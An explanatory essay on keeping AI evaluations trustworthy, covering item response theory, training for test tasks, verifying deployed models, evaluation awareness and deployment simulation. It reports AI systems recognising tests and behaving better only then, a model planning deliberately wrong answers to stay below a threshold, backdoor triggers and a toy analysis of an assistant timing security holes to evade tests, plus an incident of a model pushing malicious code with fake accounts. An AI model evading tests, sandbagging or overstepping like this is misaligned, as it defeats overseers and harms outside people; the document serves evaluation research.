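A pass mark of 60% becomes stricter if the next edition of a test is harder. To correct for this, an evaluator can include anchor questions, which appear in both editions. It can then use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to put all the questions on one scale. In the simplest version, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(b−θ)). *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applied item response theory to the answers of 102 language models. A separate scale for each benchmark worked better than one scale for all of them, so anchors are better suited to linking editions of one test than to linking different tests.

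Suppose a model at the first edition's 60% pass mark also answers 60% of the anchors correctly. A newer model answers 70% of the anchors correctly but only 60% of the new questions. The new questions appear harder than the anchors by ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.44 on the scale of b. A model at the old pass mark would answer about 49% of them correctly, so the evaluator lowers the mark to 49%.

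But suppose the anchors had leaked, and without the leak the newer model would have scored 60% on them too. The new questions are no harder than the old ones, and the pass mark should have stayed at 60%. The leak has lowered the pass mark by 11 points for every developer, even on questions nobody has seen.

Five-sixths of LiveBench's questions carry over each month and could serve as anchors for comparing scores across editions, but LiveBench publishes its questions after a month. When a test gates a decision, the evaluator should keep the anchors secret, use each one in only two editions, and discard any on which scores rise much faster than on the others.

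The evaluator can also compare the difficulty of editions that share no questions by running old open-weight models on its own computers. These models cannot have learned anything from editions written after their training, so if their scores fall from one edition to the next, the new edition is harder. This is safer than using anchors, but old models may fail all of the hardest questions, and the evaluator then cannot use their scores to compare how hard those questions are.

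### Training for the kind of question

Rotation makes memorised answers useless, but a new edition usually contains the same kinds of task as the last, so developers can still train for it. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examines the effect of training for a test's tasks without using its questions. Among 56 base models, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models with equal training compute. After the researchers gave every model the same additional training on relevant tasks, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

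A further experiment suggests that memorised questions were not the main cause of newer models' advantage. On two other tests, these models had no apparent advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Fresh questions in that format would therefore have favoured them too.

Developers can now automate this kind of preparation. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that analyses an agent's failures on a benchmark, identifies the few missing skills behind most of them, and generates environments for practising those skills. Training in these environments improved scores more than general-purpose training data did. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selects training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, but even the closest documents were only moderately similar to the questions. A search for copies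 and paraphrases of test questions would miss both methods, even if it were as thorough as the search in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions.

Such training may simply produce a better model, but the gain may not carry over to other work. *Benchmark Shadows* (2026) calls this a benchmark shadow. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports an example from two models trained on 2,000 closely related problems. The larger model gained 7.25% on the test questions most similar to those problems and lost 2.5% on the least similar.

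One remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means an identical order.

Their method needs a suitable set of practice questions for each test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) replaces this set with a single solved example. The model then practises on the test questions themselves, and the training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer. Before this practice, models that developers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning led their base model by 27 points on average. Afterwards the lead almost disappeared, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept an advantage.

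Practice before testing is a form of elicitation, so it suits evaluations of dangerous capabilities. However, the evaluator needs the weights or a fine-tuning service, and the result describes what the model could do after practice, not what the product on sale can do.

Practice would defeat the purpose of a behaviour test, because if the evaluator trains a model to behave well, its good behaviour is no evidence about the original model. The evaluator has to vary the kinds of situation as well as the questions, for instance by reserving a fifth of each edition for new kinds. If one developer's model does much better on the familiar kinds than on the new ones, and its rivals' models don't, the developer has probably trained for the test. The evaluator cannot use anchors from earlier editions to measure how hard the new kinds are, so it should report the score on those kinds separately.

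## Fixing which system is tested and checking that it is the one in use

A test result describes one particular system, which consists of a model version and its safeguards, tools, harness, reasoning setting and computing budget. Fresh, secret questions achieve little if the developer can choose this setup freely or change it after the test. The developer's best choice of setup depends on whether it wants to hide a dangerous capability or to look useful and safe.

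| Setting | To hide a dangerous capability | To look more useful or safer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Submit an earlier, weaker version | Submit a version tuned for the test |
| Safeguards | Leave refusals switched on | Use stricter filters than customers will get |
| Harness | Let the model lose track of earlier steps | Add retries that the product lacks |
| Tools | Leave out the ability to run code | Add tools that customers don't have |
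| Reasoning setting | Allow little reasoning before each answer | Use a setting few customers would pay for |
| Budget | Stop the run early | Allow many attempts |

OpenAI recommends that every evaluation report state what claim the test supports, because each claim needs a different set-up. To show what a system can do at its best, evaluators should use the strongest set-up a capable user could plausibly build. To compare systems, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test safeguards, they should attack as hard as a real attacker would, since a weak attack makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. AISI's experts found one method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied, then built a harness that reapplied it at every turn.

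OpenAI also wants reports to give the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money, with the expected cost per success where possible. If a run costs $100 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $5,000 on average. Many criminals could afford that, although a 2% success rate sounds harmless.

Few reports have given this much detail. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The proposed audit card covers these topics and the evaluators' identity, their methods and any independent review. The card makes omissions visible, but a developer can complete it truthfully and still have chosen a weak set-up.

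### Why a weak set-up gives only a lower bound

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated attacks against a corporate network and an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get these gains.

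A score from a weak set-up is only a lower bound on what a system can do, so it can prove that the system has crossed a danger threshold but not that it is below one.

The token budget used in testing can determine whether a model crosses a safety threshold. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. If the threshold were ten hours, a model would look safe on the smaller budget but dangerous on the larger one. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a fixed cap understates capability more with each generation. No model completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens.

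AISI has itself used the 2.5 million token cap, because without it the models succeeded too often for their time horizons to be calculated. Such a cap is reasonable for tracking progress between models but unsuitable for a gate, where the evaluator should raise the budget until the score stops rising. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. If the money runs out before that happens, the evaluator can extrapolate from the scores it has. A model that completes 12 steps of an attack with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million might complete about 20 with a billion, and the gate should use that projection instead of the 16.

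The developer usually knows best how to get strong performance from its model, and an evaluator cannot tell whether the developer's advice is complete. The evaluator could require the developer to disclose in writing its best set-up and its highest internal result. The pass could then lapse if anyone using ordinary public tools beats that result by a stated margin within six months, so a developer that held something back would risk losing the pass.

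### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, Meta launched Llama 4 with an arena score that put its Maverick model second. The ranked model was one of the many variants Meta had tried there. It was tuned for conversation and differed from the version anyone could download. Meta's announcement called it an experimental chat version, and a spokesperson said the company experiments with all types of custom variants. The arena's organisers said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and when they added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

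Meta's label was accurate, but a buyer who looked only at the ranking would have expected to get the second-best model. A pass should name one exact version and apply only to it. Outsiders could easily find that the ranked and released models differed because Meta had published the released model's weights. Outsiders need other methods when a model runs only on its developer's servers.

### Comparing a service's answers with the tested model's

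Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for whether two sets of answers come from the same model:

1. The evaluator picks about 25 prompts and collects roughly ten answers to each from the reference model and ten from the service.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions where both have the same token.
3. It adds the average match among the reference answers to the average match among the service's answers, then subtracts twice the average match between the two groups. The result should be close to zero if both groups come from the same model.
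4. It shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates, to see how large a result chance alone would produce.

With a 5% false-alarm rate, Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money). They used it to check 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. A difference can come from a software error or an undisclosed setting, so it does not prove dishonesty.

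An evaluator doesn't need a proprietary model's weights to check whether the service still uses the version that was tested. The evaluator can save the model's answers to a set of unpublished prompts on the day of the test, then send the same prompts to the service later and compare the answers.

A provider that expects the check can evade it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from a quantized model. A provider could also recognise known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Asking a model for its name does not help, because a hidden instruction can tell it to give a different name. Log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token, are better evidence, but the auditor needs the original weights to check them, and the provider can stop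 supplying the log probabilities.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to detect partial substitution, in which a provider answers only some requests with a different model. The auditor runs each answer through the claimed model and calculates how improbable it is. Honest providers use different settings, which can shift this measure for every answer, so the method first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable. With 200 requests, costing under $0.16, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time.

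The failure most relevant to a regulator occurred when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. The method detected none of the 10% substitutions and only 7% of the 25% substitutions. A developer that wanted to swap models would probably have a closely related model like this available.

Resellers may also supply a different model from the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 models sold through unofficial services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. An evaluator should buy access from the developer, preferably through accounts that look like any other customer's, and repeat the identity check, because a service can change models after passing.

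### Signed records, secure hardware and proofs

Stronger checks need the developer's cooperation. They start with a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights file that changes if any number in the file does. The evaluator and the developer can both sign the hash and a description of the settings on the day of the test. This takes almost no effort, but it shows only which file the evaluator tested. A further check is needed to connect that file to the answers customers receive.

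| Method | What it can show | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | The answers resemble the tested model's | Under $1 per audit |
| Compact records of each answer | An auditor with the weights can check any answer later | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus the checking |
| Secure hardware | The servers loaded the approved software and weights | 1% to 20% of throughput, or up to 40% if badly configured |
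| Cryptographic proof | The committed model produced the answer | 41 to 95 times the original computation |

*TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) describes compact records that summarise a model's internal activity as it writes. At 258 bytes per 32 tokens, the records for a billion tokens take up about 8 gigabytes, so a provider could keep them for all its traffic. An auditor who has the model's weights can recompute the records for a random sample of answers and compare them with the stored ones, which takes less time than generating the answers did. The method made no errors in the paper's trials. For a proprietary model, the auditor would have to work on the developer's premises or inside secure hardware.

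The enclaves that can protect secret questions can also prove which model is running, if the signed fingerprints cover the weights as well as the software. A customer can then compare these fingerprints with those recorded during the test. Enclaves slow the model down by an amount that varies with the equipment. On Nvidia's H100 chips, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput, but *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a loss of 11.5% to 20.2% under load. On the newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured losses of 1% to 3% on large models with a good configuration, and 30% to 40% with software as shipped. They work for Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection resists attack. Slowdowns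 of this size are no longer a serious objection, but users have to trust the chip manufacturer.

A cryptographic proof removes the need for that trust. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, then supplies an answer with a proof that the committed model produced it. Until recently this was impractical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it works on the 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4, keeps the weights secret, and costs 70 to 95 times as much as running the model.

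Solberg (2026) describes Sable, a rival to FlashProve that took 92.5 seconds on one chip to prove that 4,096 tokens came from a 32-billion-parameter model. That is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens took. Solberg notes that a Sable proof covers the whole reply, whereas a FlashProve proof covers a single token by default. But Sable's proofs gradually leak the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to reveal them, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

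Both systems prove that an output came from a version of the model rewritten in whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version has the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, although for two of the models its scores on two standard tests were within 1.7 points of the original's. The evaluator would have to test the rewritten version, and the developer would have to sell that same version.

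Proving every answer would be far too expensive, but a regulator could demand proofs for a random sample. If a provider substitutes another model for 10% of its answers, demanding proofs for 44 randomly chosen answers will expose the substitution with 99% probability. Those proofs would cost less than $3 in total at Sable's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The provider has to commit to all its answers before it learns which ones it must prove, and a missing proof has to count as a failure.

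Confirming that the system in use is the one that was tested does not show that the test was sound. A signature on the weights does not cover filters, hidden instructions or tools outside them, so the record should include those too. A model that recognises tests can have the right fingerprint and still behave worse with customers than it did in testing.

### When to test again

Developers update models after release, and an honest update can make an earlier result obsolete. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic also supplied to partners, completed all the simulated attacks AISI then had. The version AISI tested earlier completed one of these attacks in only 3 of 10 attempts.

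Staufer and colleagues suggest that every audit state the conditions under which its findings expire, such as substantial further training, a changed component or a new use. A regulator could turn this into a list of events that require a retest:

- The developer trains the model further or replaces it.
- The product gains tools, permissions or a larger budget than the evaluator tested.
- The developer loosens a safeguard or offers the system to a new kind of user.
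- Someone publishes a technique that gets much more out of the model.
- Falling prices put a larger budget within an attacker's reach.
- An identity check fails, or the system causes a serious incident.
- A fixed period passes, such as a year.

Falling prices are easy to overlook because the system doesn't change. If the price of a token falls tenfold, an attacker with $1,000 can buy 100 million tokens instead of 10 million. The evaluator can avoid some retests by initially testing with the number of tokens an attacker is likely to be able to afford by the time the pass expires.

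A full evaluation after every update would be too expensive, so the evaluator should run a short secret test first. The evaluator should compare each update with the version that passed, since a developer could otherwise make a large change in small steps. If ten updates each add two points to a dangerous capability and the alarm threshold is five points, the third update will exceed it when compared with the version that passed, but no update will exceed it when compared with the one before.

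Gao and colleagues' output test can reveal updates the developer didn't declare. It detected additional training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. Because it also reacts to harmless changes, a positive result should lead to questions and the short test before anyone withdraws a passing result.

Evaluators also change their own methods, after which old scores may not be comparable with new ones. When METR enlarged its task set and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models.

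Tests required only before public release miss models that the developer uses internally. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that in early 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its latest Mythos model to the public because of concerns about misuse. Partners still had access to Mythos, and a company's own staff can use a model before anyone outside has tested it. The first test should therefore come before the developer gives a model access to its internal systems or shares it with partners. Evaluators working inside the company could run that test, and the developer could register the model's hash on the same day. The hash would later show whether the released version is the one they tested.

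## Making a test hard to tell from ordinary use

If a model can recognise a test, it can behave well during the test and badly afterwards, so a clean record is poor evidence of what it will do later. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Some manufacturers design products to recognise tests, as Volkswagen did. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* adds the examples of smartphones that speed up during common benchmarks and HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them months later. Systems can also come to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In an experiment with digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves and mutate), researchers tried to prevent fast replication by checking for it in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in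 all others. They did not reason about tests, but selection favoured those that passed. A developer that keeps the model versions with the best safety scores applies similar selection.

If a model detects that it is being tested, its good conduct in behaviour tests and its failures in tests of dangerous capabilities become less reliable evidence, but any ability it demonstrates still counts.

### What a clean record is worth

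The same paper works through a simple game in which a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and, if no test reveals a deliberate security hole, uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is untrustworthy. A trustworthy assistant never leaves a hole.

If an untrustworthy assistant leaves holes at random in 1% of its programs, its chance of passing a test of 1,000 programs is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean record is then strong evidence that the assistant is trustworthy.

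Now suppose that the untrustworthy assistant plans ahead. It gains one point for every hole it leaves in real use, and nothing for secure code or for being kept off the market. If it recognises every test, it always passes and the company learns nothing. If it cannot tell tests from real use, it has to leave holes with the same probability p in both. Its expected gain is proportional to p(1 − p)^1000, which is highest at p = 1/1001. At that rate it passes 37% of the time and, when it passes, leaves about ten holes in 10,000 uses.

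The paper also considers assistants that only occasionally see a clear sign of where they are. The last two rows of the table give examples of this, using the same payoffs.

| Untrustworthy assistant | Chance of passing | Holes in 10,000 uses | Chance that an assistant that passed is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves holes in a fixed 1% of programs | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | Up to 10,000 | 50% |
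| Cannot tell tests from use | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Sees a sign of real use in 1% of real uses | 100% | 100 | 50% |
| Recognises 99% of tests, but sees no sign in real use | 37% | 1,000 | 27% |

In the fourth row, some real requests contain something that no test does, such as news of a recent event. The assistant's best policy is to write secure code until it sees such a sign. Adding more tests does not deter this policy, which benefits the assistant whenever the sign appears in more than about one in 1,000 real uses. In the fifth row, the assistant behaves well in the 990 tests it recognises and takes a risk only when it sees no sign of a test, so the 1,000 tests restrain it about as much as ten convincing ones would.

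Adding convincing tests barely changes the 37% chance of passing, because the assistant responds by misbehaving less often. With 100,000 such tests, the assistant would leave an average of 0.1 holes in 10,000 uses. An evaluator worried that a single fault could be disastrous would need about that many tests.

These results depend heavily on the payoffs. If the assistant valued each honest use even a thousandth as much as a hole, its best policy would be never to leave a hole, since release would be worth more to it than the gamble of leaving one. The model also assumes that the company notices every hole. An assistant that can leave holes no tester would recognise has no reason to hold back. The paper warns against treating results about toy models as results about real ones.

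### Triggers that tests seldom contain

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies a model that is harmless except when its input contains a particular trigger. The evaluator sees only the model's outputs. If a fraction ε of test inputs contain the trigger, the evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/ε queries to include it at least once with probability 1 − η. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 queries if the trigger appears in 1 of 1,000 test inputs, and about 30,000 if it appears in 1 of 10,000. In the second case, a test with 1,000 questions would have less than a 10% chance of including the trigger.

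Srivastava also proves a limit on how accurately anyone can estimate the risk in real use. Suppose the trigger appears in a fraction δ of real uses and raises the average harm by L, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random test queries, any method has an average error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m on at least one of two models, the triggered one or a safe one. If the trigger appears in 20% of real uses and always causes the maximum harm, 1,000 queries at ε = 1/10,000 leave an error of at least 4.5 percentage points.

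If the triggers for harmful behaviour are scattered at random, choosing queries cleverly does not help the evaluator find them, but they are also as rare in real use as in the test. A trigger can be rare in tests and common in use only if something distinguishes the two. Srivastava shows that cryptography could do this, by attaching to every real request a code that the model can check but the evaluator cannot produce. No feasible number of queries would then reveal the harmful behaviour. A long secret password would have much the same effect. The evaluator could get around either one by sending its questions through an ordinary customer account, where the service would add the code or password.

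The 30,000 figure assumes that the evaluator draws its inputs independently and that the trigger always produces an unmistakable fault. If the trigger produces the fault only half the time, the evaluator needs about 60,000 queries. An evaluator that can guess likely triggers needs far fewer, because it can write tests full of them. The limits on estimation also assume that the model behaves exactly like a safe one on every input without the trigger. They describe the worst case and don't show that ordinary training produces such models.

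### How often models recognise tests

In the most detailed comparison, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests. They gave a separate copy of the model the complete record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone oversees or grades it.

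| Material | Judged an evaluation when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations replayed | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

GPT-5.2 could identify almost every conventional test when asked, mostly from obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests were mostly ones where users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. An evaluator could check a new test the same way, by mixing its tasks with real requests and rewriting any that a strong model identifies. This removes only the clues that the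 checking model detects, so that model should be at least as capable as the one being tested.

The model can identify tests much more often than it mentions them in its written reasoning, either because it doesn't consider whether it is being tested or because it doesn't write its suspicion down. The second explanation is becoming more plausible. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Deciding that a task looks like a test takes much less reasoning than solving such problems.

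凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. A model that considers whether it is being evaluated may not conclude that it is, and a cautious model might also consider the question in real use. AISI's 96% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for the same model's ordinary work.

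Anthropic used a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed records of automated behaviour tests, and an AI judge looked for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the judge found such cases in 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

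### How recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognizes a test can behave better than it otherwise would. In an early example, Claude 3.7 read documents in a test stating that a high score in biology would prevent its release. The model planned some wrong answers to stay under the 50% threshold. It then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of ethics and gave the correct answers, so anyone who saw only those answers would have judged it honest.

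peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect directly. The experiment used a task designed to tempt a model to cheat, with and without an opening sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one task, and the model may have treated the sentence as a reminder to behave well.

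If the effect is real, Fable 5.2 probably cheats even more than 34% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. For example, if it recognised the test unaided in 30% of the runs without the sentence, and cheated in 7% of those, it would have cheated in about 46% of the others.

Evaluators can routinely run each scenario in two versions, one of which states that it is a test, and publish the difference in misconduct rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misconduct from 10% to 5%, they need about 430 runs of each version. A large difference shows that the model's good conduct depends on whether it believes it is being tested. A small difference is reassuring only if the model did not recognise the unlabelled version as a test.

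### When a realistic test reaches real people

The simplest way to make a test realistic is to connect it to the real world, but the test can then affect people outside it, as happened at AISI in July 2026. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking task on a simulated network, with internet access because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

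*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things. A model's belief that it is being tested can therefore accompany worse behaviour as well as better, and may be only an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. If a gate disregarded such cases, a model could pass it despite making the same mistake as Mythos 5, which took real people to be part of a test.

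Newer models behaved better in the follow-up work. Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this came from better training or from the models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs tests. AISI had resumed most of its evaluations by October. These controls are necessary, but a model may recognise a test by the restrictions around it. Evaluators therefore need realistic copies of outside services that the model can act on without reaching anyone outside the test.

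### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation takes its realism from past conversations instead of live access. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model and removes information that identifies the users.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
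4. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misconduct, and AI graders count the known kinds. The counts serve as forecasts of how often each will occur after release.
5. After release, the same graders measure real conversations, and the developer compares the results with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, and left out business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files. Their forecasts covered 20 kinds of misconduct, from producing forbidden sexual content to deceiving users about tool use.

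GPT-5.2 judged the replayed conversations to be evaluations about as often as it did real ones, as the table above shows. But the earlier replies in those conversations were GPT-5.2's own. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that contain an older model's replies, and it might notice that it didn't write them. Evaluators should therefore repeat the measurements with each new model.

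The researchers fixed only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, although those forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

The simulation did best at predicting whether each kind of misconduct would become more or less common. Among kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, or 92%. OpenAI's existing method, which uses prompts that caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13, or 54%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 92% runs from 64% to nearly 100%. The existing method covers only forbidden content. When Williams and colleagues included the other kinds of misconduct, the simulation's accuracy was 84%.

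OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts of exact frequencies were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. At that error, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be forecast as about 15 or 7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation's software and the real service. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

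Across all 20 kinds of misconduct, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They were closer for 11 of the 20. Where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer in 8 of 11 cases, but that comparison favours the simulation because it includes only cases where assuming no change has to be badly wrong, and nobody knows before release which cases those will be.

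The simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is useful evidence that replaying conversations can expose a problem nobody has listed, but it comes from one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so tests for rare disasters still have to create the dangerous situation deliberately.

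### Simulating the tools that agents use

An agent's work is harder to replay because it depends on files, websites and other services that change. Letting an unreleased model use the live services could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the services' responses. To make the imitation convincing, they gave the second model the original record of the work, a copy of the software project as it stood at the time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to outside services.

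They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. A version of GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real record from pairs of one real and one simulated. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time with a basic imitation and 49.5% of the time with all the additions, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the researchers had improved the imitation against this same judge over eight rounds, and a stronger or different model might still find flaws in it.

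### Who has the conversations

The developer holds the best data for this method. To test how well an outsider could use it, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data to 2.44 with WildChat. With WildChat, the method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also can't see the model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for deception and similar misconduct was 3.1 instead of 2.5, though that difference could be due to chance.

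WildChat is good enough for a rough comparison between companies, but a gate should not depend on it. Any developer can train on a public collection, and WildChat's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are unlike much of what people now ask agents to do. Recent private conversations are more representative, but the developer may have trained on those too, since they come from users who allow training on their conversations. The sample should therefore contain only conversations that took place after the developer finished training the new model.

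A developer that runs the whole procedure can also choose a favourable sample or a lenient grader. An independent evaluator with enough access could draw the sample, keep the grading instructions secret, and publish a cryptographic hash of the forecasts before release. The evaluator would also have to measure the real conversations after release, or the developer would be checking its own forecasts.

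### Looking inside the model

White-box checks can detect that a model recognises a test even when it doesn't write this down. An evaluator with access to the model's internal activity can train a probe, a small program that estimates from that activity whether the model is treating the situation as a test. The evaluator could also try to suppress the activity associated with tests and rerun the scenario. If misconduct increases, the original good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test, although the suppression may also disturb the model in other ways.

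A probe's mistakes matter most when what it detects is rare. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time, whether or not a trigger is active inside the model, and flags 10.8% of real inputs. The formula Srivastava gives for correcting such counts puts the true share at (10.8% − 10%)/0.8, or 1%, so more than nine in ten flags are false. The probe can estimate how common the trigger is, but a single flag is weak evidence that the trigger is active.

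Srivastava also claims that, with a probe, a stated number of samples is enough to estimate the total harm in real use accurately. That result depends on a second correction, for the harm caused when the trigger is active, which is wrong. If the model in the example always does harm when the trigger is active and never otherwise, the formula gives about 9% instead of 100%. The advantage of looking inside the model remains, but evaluators should not use the stated sample size to plan a test.

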